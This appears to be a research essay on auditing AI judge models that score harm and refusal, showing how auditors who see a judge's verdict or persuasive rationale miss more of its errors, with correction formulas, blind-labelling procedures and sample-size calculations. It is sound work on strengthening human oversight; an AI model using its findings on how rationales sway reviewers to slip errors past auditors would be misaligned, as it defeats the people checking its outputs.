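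The results should carry over best when a harm score depends on an outside fact, such as what a new slang term means or whether two chemicals react as claimed in the answer. The auditor is then checking a fact, and a quotation from a reliable source should help for the same reason it helped the DeepMind raters.

They apply least well to disputes about policy. Suppose a model declines to write a threatening letter but describes in general terms what such letters contain. An auditor and a judge may agree on what the answer says and still disagree about whether it is harmful, so quoting it can't settle the dispute. The relevant evidence is the applicable policy clause or a similar case the team has already decided.

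Some researchers think that arguments are most valuable in hard cases about values, context or intent. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, describes a division of labour in which models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts good reasons to consider in the hard ones. It also describes systems that highlight the relevant policy clauses for the reviewer.

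However, the survey bases its case for giving reasons on the legitimacy of decisions, not on measurements showing that reviewers catch more errors. The praise experiment comes closest to testing whether reasons have that effect, because its participants also had to apply a written standard to a short text. The AI's reasons lowered their catch rate. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* found that the persuasiveness of explanations varied with the prompt that produced them. Quoting a clause from the policy would give the auditor the rule without the judge's argument for applying it, but none of these studies compared quoted clauses with arguments.

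Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in a good judge's output. The AI was wrong on 20% of the praise messages, about 30% of the wildlife answers, 40% of the difficult Gemini sentences and half of the claims that Warren and colleagues used. A display that did no measurable harm at those rates might be less safe when errors are rare.

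## Does letting auditors see the judge's output make the judge look more accurate?

In the display experiments, researchers had a reference label for every item before anyone took part, so they could count the errors that people missed. An evaluation team rarely has such labels, so it asks auditors to label a sample, treats their labels as the reference and reports how often the judge matches them. If the auditors have seen the judge's output, it may have influenced the labels used to test the judge.

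If an auditor of the moss reply reads the rationale and accepts the judge's mistaken verdict of "refused", that verdict becomes the reference label and the judge's error is counted as correct. An auditor who copied every verdict would give any judge a score of 100%. For a similar reason, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) does not use models to produce its reference labels. If a model supplied them, the score would measure agreement between two models, and the judge would be marked correct wherever both made the same mistake.

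### One model, two sets of human labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts in which New York residents discussed COVID-19 vaccines and local services. Workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five workers read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

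One group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as options already highlighted on the form. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the unaided labels and against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions in plain text. They used the F1 score, which for a single theme is

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + M + P}$$

where $B$ is the number of excerpts to which both GPT-4 and the people gave the theme, $M$ the number to which only the model gave it, and $P$ the number to which only the people did. If each side gives a theme to 20 excerpts and they share 10, F1 is 0.5.

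GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. The open model Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same test with its own suggestions.

The effect varied by theme. By majority vote, unaided reviewers identified 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while reviewers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions identified 19. For discussion of life after the pandemic, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.81 either way, presumably because reviewers already agreed with it.

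Common quality checks would not have revealed the problem. Workers with suggestions failed comprehension questions about as often as workers without them, and they felt more confident. Agreement among annotators was also misleading. All five workers backed only 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked without help, but 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions in advance. Because the workers with highlighted suggestions had all started from the same answers, their agreement was weaker evidence of reliable labels than a team would normally assume.

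Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since people overlook things in long labelling jobs. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, compared routine human labels with an expert's later review of disputed texts. The routine labels were usually right, but for most categories the labellers had missed about half of the texts that needed one. Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key beyond the crowd's own labels, so they can't tell how much of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came from better labelling and how much came from deference. A team that had only the 0.79 figure couldn't separate the two either.

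The setting of this evidence differs a fair amount from a safety audit. The workers saw labels without rationales, on a subjective task unrelated to harm or refusal, and domain experts might defer less. The judge's initial agreement with independent labels also left a lot of room for inflation, whereas a judge that already matches such labels on 95% of items can gain at most five percentage points.

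### How much the rationale adds

The praise experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the rationale's own share. GPT-4 mislabelled 20% of the tutors' messages. If the researchers had used the participants' answers as reference labels, GPT-4 would have appeared to make the following share of errors. (These figures come from the rounded catch and false overturn rates.)

| What participants saw | GPT-4's apparent error rate |
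|---|---|
| No AI label | 29% |
| Label | 19% |
| Label and reasoning | 16% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 14% |

Showing auditors the judge's label accounts for most of the drop, and showing its reasoning as well adds another three or four points to the drop. A team that showed auditors both would have reported 86% accuracy for a judge that was right 80% of the time.

The first row is also wrong, but in the other direction. It understates GPT-4's accuracy because unaided participants overturned so many correct labels. Blind labels are independent of the judge, but they still contain the auditors' own mistakes.

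### Which errors disappear from the count

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 participants ten tables each from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants checked the figure against the table. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether participants had to correct any figure they rejected, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong.

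Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect. Requiring people to supply the right figure made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. An audit form that requires a new label and a reason for every overturn, but nothing for an acceptance, could therefore make a judge look better without changing how well auditors label.

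The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and similar slips, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the written rules for which figures counted, although those rules were on every screen. Two judges with the same number of errors could get very different scores from the same auditors if one made slips and the other misapplied the policy. Many errors in harm scoring are misapplications of policy.

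People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. A judge's measured accuracy may therefore depend on who audits it.

Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused people to miss. The rule-based errors may have been hard to recognise even without a suggestion. Participants also saw no rationales, and the task was factual, with one right answer per table.

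### A small test that found little difference

Blind labelling takes longer, and one team decided that it wasn't worth the extra time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's labels for the emotions and other qualities of 40 Polish texts. The annotators agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The team went back to showing the labels when the annotators checked another 160 texts.

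This is the only direct evidence here that seeing a model's labels may barely matter, and it is weak. It comes from two annotators, and the paper gives no figure for the drop. The annotators had already spent a round correcting the model's labels, so they may have learned how it tended to answer.

The published agreement scores don't settle the question. The two annotators each agreed with the model slightly more (0.82 and 0.80) than with each other (0.79). This could be because both relied on the model's suggestions, or because the model captured the consensus well.

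The time saving may not generalize either. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although those who got suggestions also had to rate them.

### How published benchmarks check their judges

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether personal assistants reveal users' secrets. A panel of judge models decides whether each conversation contains a leak. One person independently labelled 100 conversations under the same rule as the judges, which counted only full and explicit disclosures as leaks. The person's labels matched the panel's decisions on 93 of them.

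In all seven disagreements, the assistant had given a strong hint or part of the secret, which the judges called a leak and the person, following the strict rule, did not. The judges therefore err by recording too many leaks, because they count hints and partial disclosures. A rationale might have hidden this pattern, since "the assistant revealed details of the party" sounds like a good reason to record a leak. Because the sample was only 100, seven disagreements are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

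Independent labels also let us compare the judge's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On the main outcome, Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between judge and human, which is modest but close to the 0.54 between the two humans. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people label 90 responses for rubric violations, with two people labelling each response. Kappa between the judge and the people was 0.71, within 0.05 of kappa between the people. If the annotators had all read the judge's output first, both kinds of agreement would probably have risen, and the comparison would have been meaningless.

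OpenAI's human check of its automated safety graders was also independent, but it was designed for a different question. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 prompts and had three to five people review each comparison. The reviewers saw two anonymous answers in random order and rated the safety of each. The team did not show them OpenAI's content policy because it wanted the reviewers' own views of what was safe.

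The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% for the older o3, and the automated graders also ranked GPT-5 Thinking higher. This agreement supports the ranking of the two models but doesn't establish the graders' error rate, since disagreements between reviewers and graders about individual answers might only reflect different standards.

*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial research, used the opposite design. Two experts reviewed 11,400 outputs from its judge models and marked each one "valid" or "invalid". They saw the question, the tested model's answer, a reference answer, the rubric, and the judge's scores and explanation. Each expert accepted about 93% of the outputs on error correction and 85% to 87% of those on analysis.

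Those acceptance rates are hard to interpret as accuracy. Experts counted an output as valid if its scores were "broadly consistent" with the rubric and their own judgement, which is a lower bar than choosing the same score without seeing the judge's. Experts could also reject an output for a vague explanation, so some invalid outputs may have had the right score. The paper cites kappas of 0.79 and 0.76 in support of its judges, but these measure how much the experts agreed with each other about validity. Two experts may both accept a wrong score because they find the same rationale convincing.

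The design shows whether experts find the explanations acceptable, and it let two people review thousands of cases. But it can't replace a check in which the experts themselves score the answers.

### The same rule in medicine

Researchers evaluate a new medical test by comparing it with a reference standard, such as a biopsy. The person who interprets the reference standard should not know the new test's result. In an audit, the judge model corresponds to the new test and the auditor's label to the reference standard.

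Reviewers of medical studies mark down work that breaks this rule. *Diagnostic value of ultrasonography for the detection of disc displacements*, a review about the jaw joint, rated one study at high risk of bias because its researchers had read the reference results without blinding. It rated four more as unclear because it could not confirm that they had blinded their readers. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, one of the 30 items on the reporting checklist *STARD 2015* is whether the people reading the tests were masked, meaning blind to the other result.

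A related fault, incorporation bias, can arise when a test's result forms part of the reference standard used to evaluate it. An audit has nearly the same fault if it starts from the judge's verdict and changes it only when someone objects. Medical researchers often don't follow their own rules. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infections in newborns. In ten of them, a rival test in the comparison was also part of the reference diagnosis, and only two reported anything about masking.

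*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a lack of blinding can cause larger distortions when a reading depends on subjective assessment. This point is about people reading the new test, but the same reasoning applies to auditors. Whether a partly helpful answer is "harmful" is often more subjective than whether a biopsy contains cancer cells, so there is at least as much reason to blind auditors to the judge's output. We can't tell from the medical rule how large the bias would be for a judge model.

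### Correcting the measured error rate

A team that knows how often its auditors err can correct for their mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a judge gets 200 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and auditors check all 1,000. In blind review, they catch 60% of the judge's errors and overturn 8% of its correct verdicts. When they can see the judge's rationales, they catch only 35% of the errors and overturn 3% of the correct verdicts.

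| | Blind review | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overturned (of 200) | 120 | 70 |
| Right verdicts overturned (of 800) | 64 | 24 |
| Apparent errors (of 1,000) | 184 | 94 |
| Apparent error rate | 18.4% | 9.4% |

The judge's output is the same in both columns, but showing the rationales roughly halves its apparent error rate.

The blind figure is close to the true 20% partly by luck, because the 80 errors that auditors missed nearly cancel the 64 correct verdicts they overturned. If the judge's true error rate were 2%, the same blind auditors would report 9.0%, and auditors who saw rationales would report 3.6%. So an uncorrected blind audit can make a very good judge look much worse than it is.

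To derive the correction, let $a$ be the apparent error rate. As before, $e$ is the judge's true error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false overturn rate. The apparent errors are all the verdicts that auditors overturn, so

$$a = e\,c + (1 - e)\,f = f + e\,(c - f)$$

Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{a - f}{c - f}$$

In the example,

$$\frac{0.184 - 0.08}{0.60 - 0.08} = \frac{0.104}{0.52} = 20\%, \qquad \frac{0.094 - 0.03}{0.35 - 0.03} = \frac{0.064}{0.32} = 20\%$$

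Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models that score answers. This section applies it to auditors who score a judge.

Both audits recover the right answer, but the one with rationales gives a noisier estimate. Each extra 10 points of true error adds 5.2 points to the blind auditors' count but only 3.2 points to the count with rationales. The correction has to magnify the weaker signal more, which also magnifies chance variation. A one-point fluctuation in the apparent rate moves the blind estimate by 1.9 points and the estimate with rationales by 3.1.

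If the team knew $c$ and $f$ exactly, a 95% interval from 1,000 verdicts would be 20% plus or minus 4.6 points for blind review and 5.7 points for review with rationales. Review with rationales would need about 1,500 verdicts to produce an interval as narrow as the one from blind review.

In practice the team must estimate $c$ and $f$ from verdicts whose correct labels it already has, and those labels must not depend on the judge. This adds more noise. In the notation used here, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate is

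$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{e}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-e)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_r} + e^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_w}}{(c - f)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of audited verdicts, and $m_r$ and $m_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts used to estimate the two rates. With 200 right and 50 wrong verdicts, the margins grow to about 9 points for blind review and 12 with rationales.

The squared gap between the two rates is in the denominator, so the estimate deteriorates quickly as auditors become less able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this gap is small. If auditors accept everything, $c$ and $f$ are both zero and the formula is undefined.

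*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an automated checker flagged nothing in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. The corrected estimate therefore could not rise above zero. Likewise, if an audit overturns none of the judge's verdicts, no formula can recover the judge's errors from it.

The rates must also come from the same display as the audit. If the team measured its auditors in blind review and then showed them rationales in the real audit, it would calculate

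$$\frac{0.094 - 0.08}{0.60 - 0.08} \approx 2.7\%$$

for a judge that is wrong 20% of the time.

Even with the right display, the correction assumes that each of the two rates is the same for every item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a model that compares reviewers' comments, lists this assumption as a limitation. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption can fail badly, since their participants caught most slips but under a third of rule-based errors.

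Suppose auditors catch 80% of slips and 30% of policy errors, and overturn 5% of correct verdicts. A team that estimates the catch rate from an even mix of the two error types will get 55%. If the judge is wrong on 20% of items and all of its errors are policy errors, auditors will report an apparent error rate of 10%. Correcting for the 55% catch rate and the 5% overturn rate also gives 10%, half the true rate.

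## How can an evaluation team test and limit the effect on its own auditors?

To apply the correction for auditors' mistakes, the team needs to have measured its auditors' catch rate and false overturn rate with the display they use. Published experiments can't supply these rates because they tested other people on other tasks, but a team can run its own test. It can also have auditors record a label before they see the judge's output, so that the output can't sway that label.

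### Decide what the audit is for

An evaluation team can use an audit to estimate how often the judge is wrong or to correct individual verdicts before anyone uses them. Estimating the error rate requires labels that are independent of the judge. Correcting verdicts only requires the final label to be right, whether the auditor or the judge reached it first. The team should choose the audit's purpose before drawing a sample, because the purpose determines which steps it can skip.

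### The audit, step by step

To estimate an error rate, the team draws verdicts at random, either overall or within groups. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect research-integrity norms, took 200 responses from each of five ways of framing a prompt. Three people independently labelled all 1,000 using the judges' rubric. Equal groups guarantee enough examples of each framing, which helped here because agreement was lowest on covert prompts. If some framings are more common than others in the full test, the team has to weight the groups to match. It should also report missing verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two judges, agreed with the human majority 91.5% of the time, but that figure excludes 27 responses for which it returned no usable verdict.

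When the goal is to correct wrong verdicts, random sampling wastes time because most verdicts are right. The team can find more errors by checking verdicts that are likely to be wrong, such as the "not harmful" verdicts of a judge that tends to miss harm, or cases on which two judges disagree. It can't calculate an overall error rate from that sample alone.

The auditor reads the prompt, the response and the rubric, and records a label and a confidence rating before seeing anything from the judge. This requires reading every item in full. If the audit is only meant to estimate the judge's error rate, the auditor can stop here, and software can compare the labels with the judge's verdicts.

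Some disagreements between the auditor and the judge will be the auditor's mistakes, so a second person should recheck them. That person should also label a random share of the agreements, without being told which items are disagreements. Rechecking the disagreements alone can only lower the judge's apparent error rate, because nobody looks again at the errors that the auditor and the judge share.

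If the audit continues, the order in which auditors see the remaining material matters. Forensic scientists control this order with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner describes the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure then limits the changes the examiner may make and requires a record of them, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this approach partly because of findings about circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, in which the laboratory had matched a fingerprint to the wrong man. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

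By those criteria, auditors would see evidence excerpts after the response and the rubric, but before the verdict and the rationale. Quotations did no measurable harm in the fact-checking experiments, but excerpts chosen by the judge can reveal its verdict, as the apology alone would for the moss reply. A separate search for passages relevant to either label reduces this risk. The search takes an extra model run and some of the auditor's time, so it is worthwhile for a long transcript but not for a four-line reply.

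The form should show the verdict and the rationale on separate screens and ask for a label after each. Suppose an auditor labels the moss reply "answered", keeps that label after seeing the verdict "refused", and switches to "refused" after reading the rationale. The record then shows when the label changed. The auditor should also give a short reason. If the reason is "the assistant only gives general caution", the wording has come straight from the rationale, so a colleague should review the label.

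The form should require a reason whether or not the auditor changes the label, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection meant extra work. The team keeps both labels, using the blind one to estimate the judge's error rate and the final one in the corrected results.

| Step | Main cost | Estimating the error rate | Correcting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
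| Random sample | Most of the verdicts are right | Keep | Replace with verdicts that are likely to be wrong |
| Blind label | A full reading, and some good advice ignored later | Keep | Drop where the judge is more accurate than the auditor |
| Evidence excerpts | A separate search and a second look | Drop | Keep for long transcripts |
| Verdict | Some right labels change to wrong ones | Hide from auditors | Keep |
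| Rationale | More reading and possible persuasion | Drop | Optional until the team has tested it |
| Record of changes | A short reason for each decision | Drop if auditors see only the response | Keep |

Research on judge models already uses staged reviews. In *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge serial drama, five reviewers rated whether the models' rationales were reasonable and whether evidence supported them before seeing the reasons people had given. This is a precedent for recording an opinion before a reveal, but the reviewers rated rationales rather than labeling the material blind, and the study doesn't show that recording an opinion first catches more errors.

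### What deciding first gains and costs

Several experiments have compared people who decide before seeing AI advice with people who see it from the start. None used harm or refusal scores, so they are indirect evidence about auditors.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to decide before seeing AI advice, see the advice first, or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and the reasoning behind it. The advice was right for six scenarios and misleading for the other six.

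When the advice was misleading, people who decided first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% of those who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. Deciding first could still reduce accuracy when the advice is right, because the confidence interval for that small gap extends to a loss of roughly 12 points.

Yan also recorded how people changed their answers after the reveal. Good advice turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.5% of cases, and misleading advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10.3%. If auditors behaved the same way with 100 verdicts from a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, the reveal would correct about 18 labels and make one wrong. This would greatly help a team correcting verdicts but hurt a team that wants an independent estimate, because both kinds of change bring the labels closer to the judge's.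 Trained auditors should make fewer mistakes before the reveal than these students did, so they would gain less from it.

Judging a case before seeing an AI's assessment can lose most of its benefit if people may then revise their answers. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely it was that defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in the last of three cases. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. But after the people who judged first saw the assessment and could keep or change their answers, only 43.2% were right. An audit that saves only the final label would therefore lose most of the accuracy gained by having auditors label first.

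In that experiment, only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong assessment, but another 67 settled on "medium" when the statements supported "high" or "low". A team using a graded harm scale should therefore count partial moves towards the judge's score as well as full reversals.

Experts may make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice after making their own decision. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The eight who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's output, though the AI was more accurate (94% versus 90%). On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, they did slightly better than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists,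 these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper also reviews two earlier experiments with lay participants, one of which found a marginal gain from deciding first and the other no difference.

The effect on auditing time is uncertain. Both groups of radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average, whereas Langner and colleagues found that hiding a model's labels made annotation take about 50% longer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took more time over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more good advice. Telling people that more was at stake did not clearly help, and if anything they deferred more to the AI when it was wrong. A team probably can't fix overreliance by telling auditors that the audit is important.

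### Telling auditors what their job is

People who oversee an AI system may not know whether to redo its work or look for its mistakes. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops, each with three people with grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had correctly graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

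Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their grade with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated or useless. Some then focused on particular groups, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students the AI had narrowly failed. Others considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

When the participants designed their own interfaces, two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept a single button to finish the task, hoping to avoid slipping back into grading. One of those groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. The workshops did not measure how many of the AI's errors people caught, so they show how people understood the job but not which approach works best.

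Estimating an error rate requires the regrading that these participants disliked. Auditors doing this need an instruction like "Score each response yourself, as if no judge existed", and a sample that is small enough to finish and chosen for them. If they pick the items themselves, they may drift towards easy cases, and the sample will no longer be random.

When the goal is to correct verdicts, the team should tell auditors something like "Find wrong verdicts in this list and flag them", and have a colleague make the repairs. Removing the accept button suits this task. The button should stay when the goal is an estimate, because an untouched verdict could mean that the auditor agreed with it or never read it.

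### A randomised test of the display

A team can test whether rationales affect its own auditors by randomly assigning them to the three displays from the moss example: blind review, the verdict alone, and the verdict with its rationale.

The test items need reference labels that at least two people have agreed on without seeing the judge's output. Dropping items people can't agree on makes the test cleaner but also easier than a real audit. The wrong verdicts and their rationales should both come from the judge, because an invented rationale for a planted error may be more or less persuasive than a real one.

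Genuine judge errors take work to collect. In the *SciIntBench* audit, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human majority on about 92 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 83. A careful review of 1,000 responses therefore gives a team fewer than 100 known errors per judge, though many auditors can label the same errors.

Each auditor should see an item only once, and each item should appear equally often in every display. If auditors work with all three displays, the team should present them in blocks and randomise the order, because people improve with practice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. If the rationale display always came last, the team could mistake that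 kind of improvement for an effect of the rationales.

A team that also wants to test evidence excerpts can randomise them separately. Chen and colleagues found no sign that highlighting changed the effect of written reasoning on overreliance ($p = 0.79$), although with only 95 participants they could have missed a modest interaction.

### What to measure

The main outcomes are the catch rate and the false overturn rate, and the team should report them together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and by that logic an auditor who merely becomes more suspicious will raise both rates.

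The team should report results for harm and refusal separately, because rationales may help auditors with one and mislead them on the other, and an average over both could then show no effect. Within harm scoring, the team should also separate missed harm from false alarms if it has enough cases of each. On a scale with more than two levels, it should count an auditor as catching a judge's error only if the auditor's new label is correct.

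Time and confidence are useful measures but can't replace the two rates. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Confidence was equally uninformative in the coding experiment. When people missed a hidden defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time was more informative. People took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repairs. Extra checking was also a poor guide. People checked beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but they produced evidence that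 could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to see what the evidence meant.

### How a surplus of errors changes the auditors

If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, about 90% of the items in a random test will be correct verdicts. If the team adds known errors until they make up, say, 30% of the items, it needs far fewer items to test how well auditors catch them. The higher error rate also changes how auditors behave, because people look for common things differently from rare ones.

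*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one ($g = -1.80$), while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed ($g = 0.13$, not significant). Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the true effect may be weaker. The effect may also differ for auditors, because judging an argument is quite different from searching an image.

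In an invented example, auditors catch 60% of wrong verdicts and overturn 8% of right ones when 30% of the verdicts are wrong. If errors become rare and the auditors' threshold for overturning a verdict rises by 0.4 standard deviations, with no change in their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, they will catch 44% of the wrong verdicts and overturn about 4% of the right ones. The rarity of errors alone would then lower the catch rate by about as much as a harmful display might.

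All three displays therefore need the same share of errors. The difference in catch rates between displays is then reasonably trustworthy, but the rates don't predict how many errors auditors will catch in everyday work, so the team shouldn't put them into the correction formula. The difference may also change with the share of errors, since a reassuring rationale might lower the catch rate more when auditors expect few errors. A team can check this by giving some auditors a set with 10% errors.

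The evaluation team should also wait until the end to tell auditors how they did. In the visual search studies, shifts were larger when participants got feedback after every item, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare.

An evaluation team can use the same tendency to make auditors more alert during real audits. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on an app where 290 people classified images of white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. By analogy, adding known errors to an audit and giving auditors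 feedback on them should raise both the catch rate and the false overturn rate. The team would have to exclude the added items from its error estimate and measure its auditors' accuracy with the same added errors and feedback in place.

Other evidence suggests that expectations should be modest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

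A second blind auditor may therefore be the better choice, but a majority vote will still miss a problem that most of the auditors miss. In earlier data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and majority votes among seven people missed even more. Following up every objection that any auditor raises is safer than relying on a vote.

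Alertness may also fade quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds for audits, a batch of known errors at the start of the day would do little to keep auditors alert in the afternoon, so a team should scatter the errors at random.

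### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of judgements of wrong verdicts per display is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 173$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. At a judge error rate of 10%, auditors would have to read about 1,730 random verdicts per display to meet 173 wrong ones.

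That figure treats every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same auditor tend to be alike, since some people are more trusting than others. If each auditor judges $m$ wrong verdicts and those judgements have correlation $\rho$, the team has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With 20 judgements per auditor and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each display needs about 337 judgements, or 17 auditors.

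| Fall in catch rate | Wrong verdicts per display, if independent | With 20 per auditor | All verdicts per display, 10% wrong | All verdicts per display, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 173 | 337 | 3,370 | 1,123 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 756 | 7,560 | 2,520 |
| 60% to 54% | 1,068 | 2,082 | 20,820 | 6,940 |

(The last two columns include the adjustment for similar judgements.)

Testing for the 15-point fall across three displays would take about 10,100 judgements, or roughly 505 hours at three minutes each. Using a sample with extra errors would reduce this to about 3,400 judgements, or roughly 170 hours. Drawing separate conclusions about harm and refusal would double the work.

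The bottom row may be the realistic one. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers showed a fall of about 15 points between no AI help and the full output, including the verdict. In the praise experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding written reasoning to a label lowered the catch rate by only six points. A test that can detect only a 15-point fall would probably miss an effect that small.

Having each auditor read more items can't make up for having too few auditors. With a correlation of 0.05, the test for a 15-point fall needs at least nine people per display, however many verdicts each person reads, because $n\rho$ is about 8.6. A team with fewer auditors should have everyone use all three displays, so that each person's general level of trust largely cancels out. It should also use many different errors, since a few unusual ones could otherwise determine the result.

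A result of "no significant difference" may not rule out a meaningful drop in the catch rate. If a test with 173 independent judgements per display found identical catch rates of 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 10. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it could tolerate and check whether the interval rules that out. If it can't run a test that precise, it can still hide the rationale until the auditor has recorded a label.
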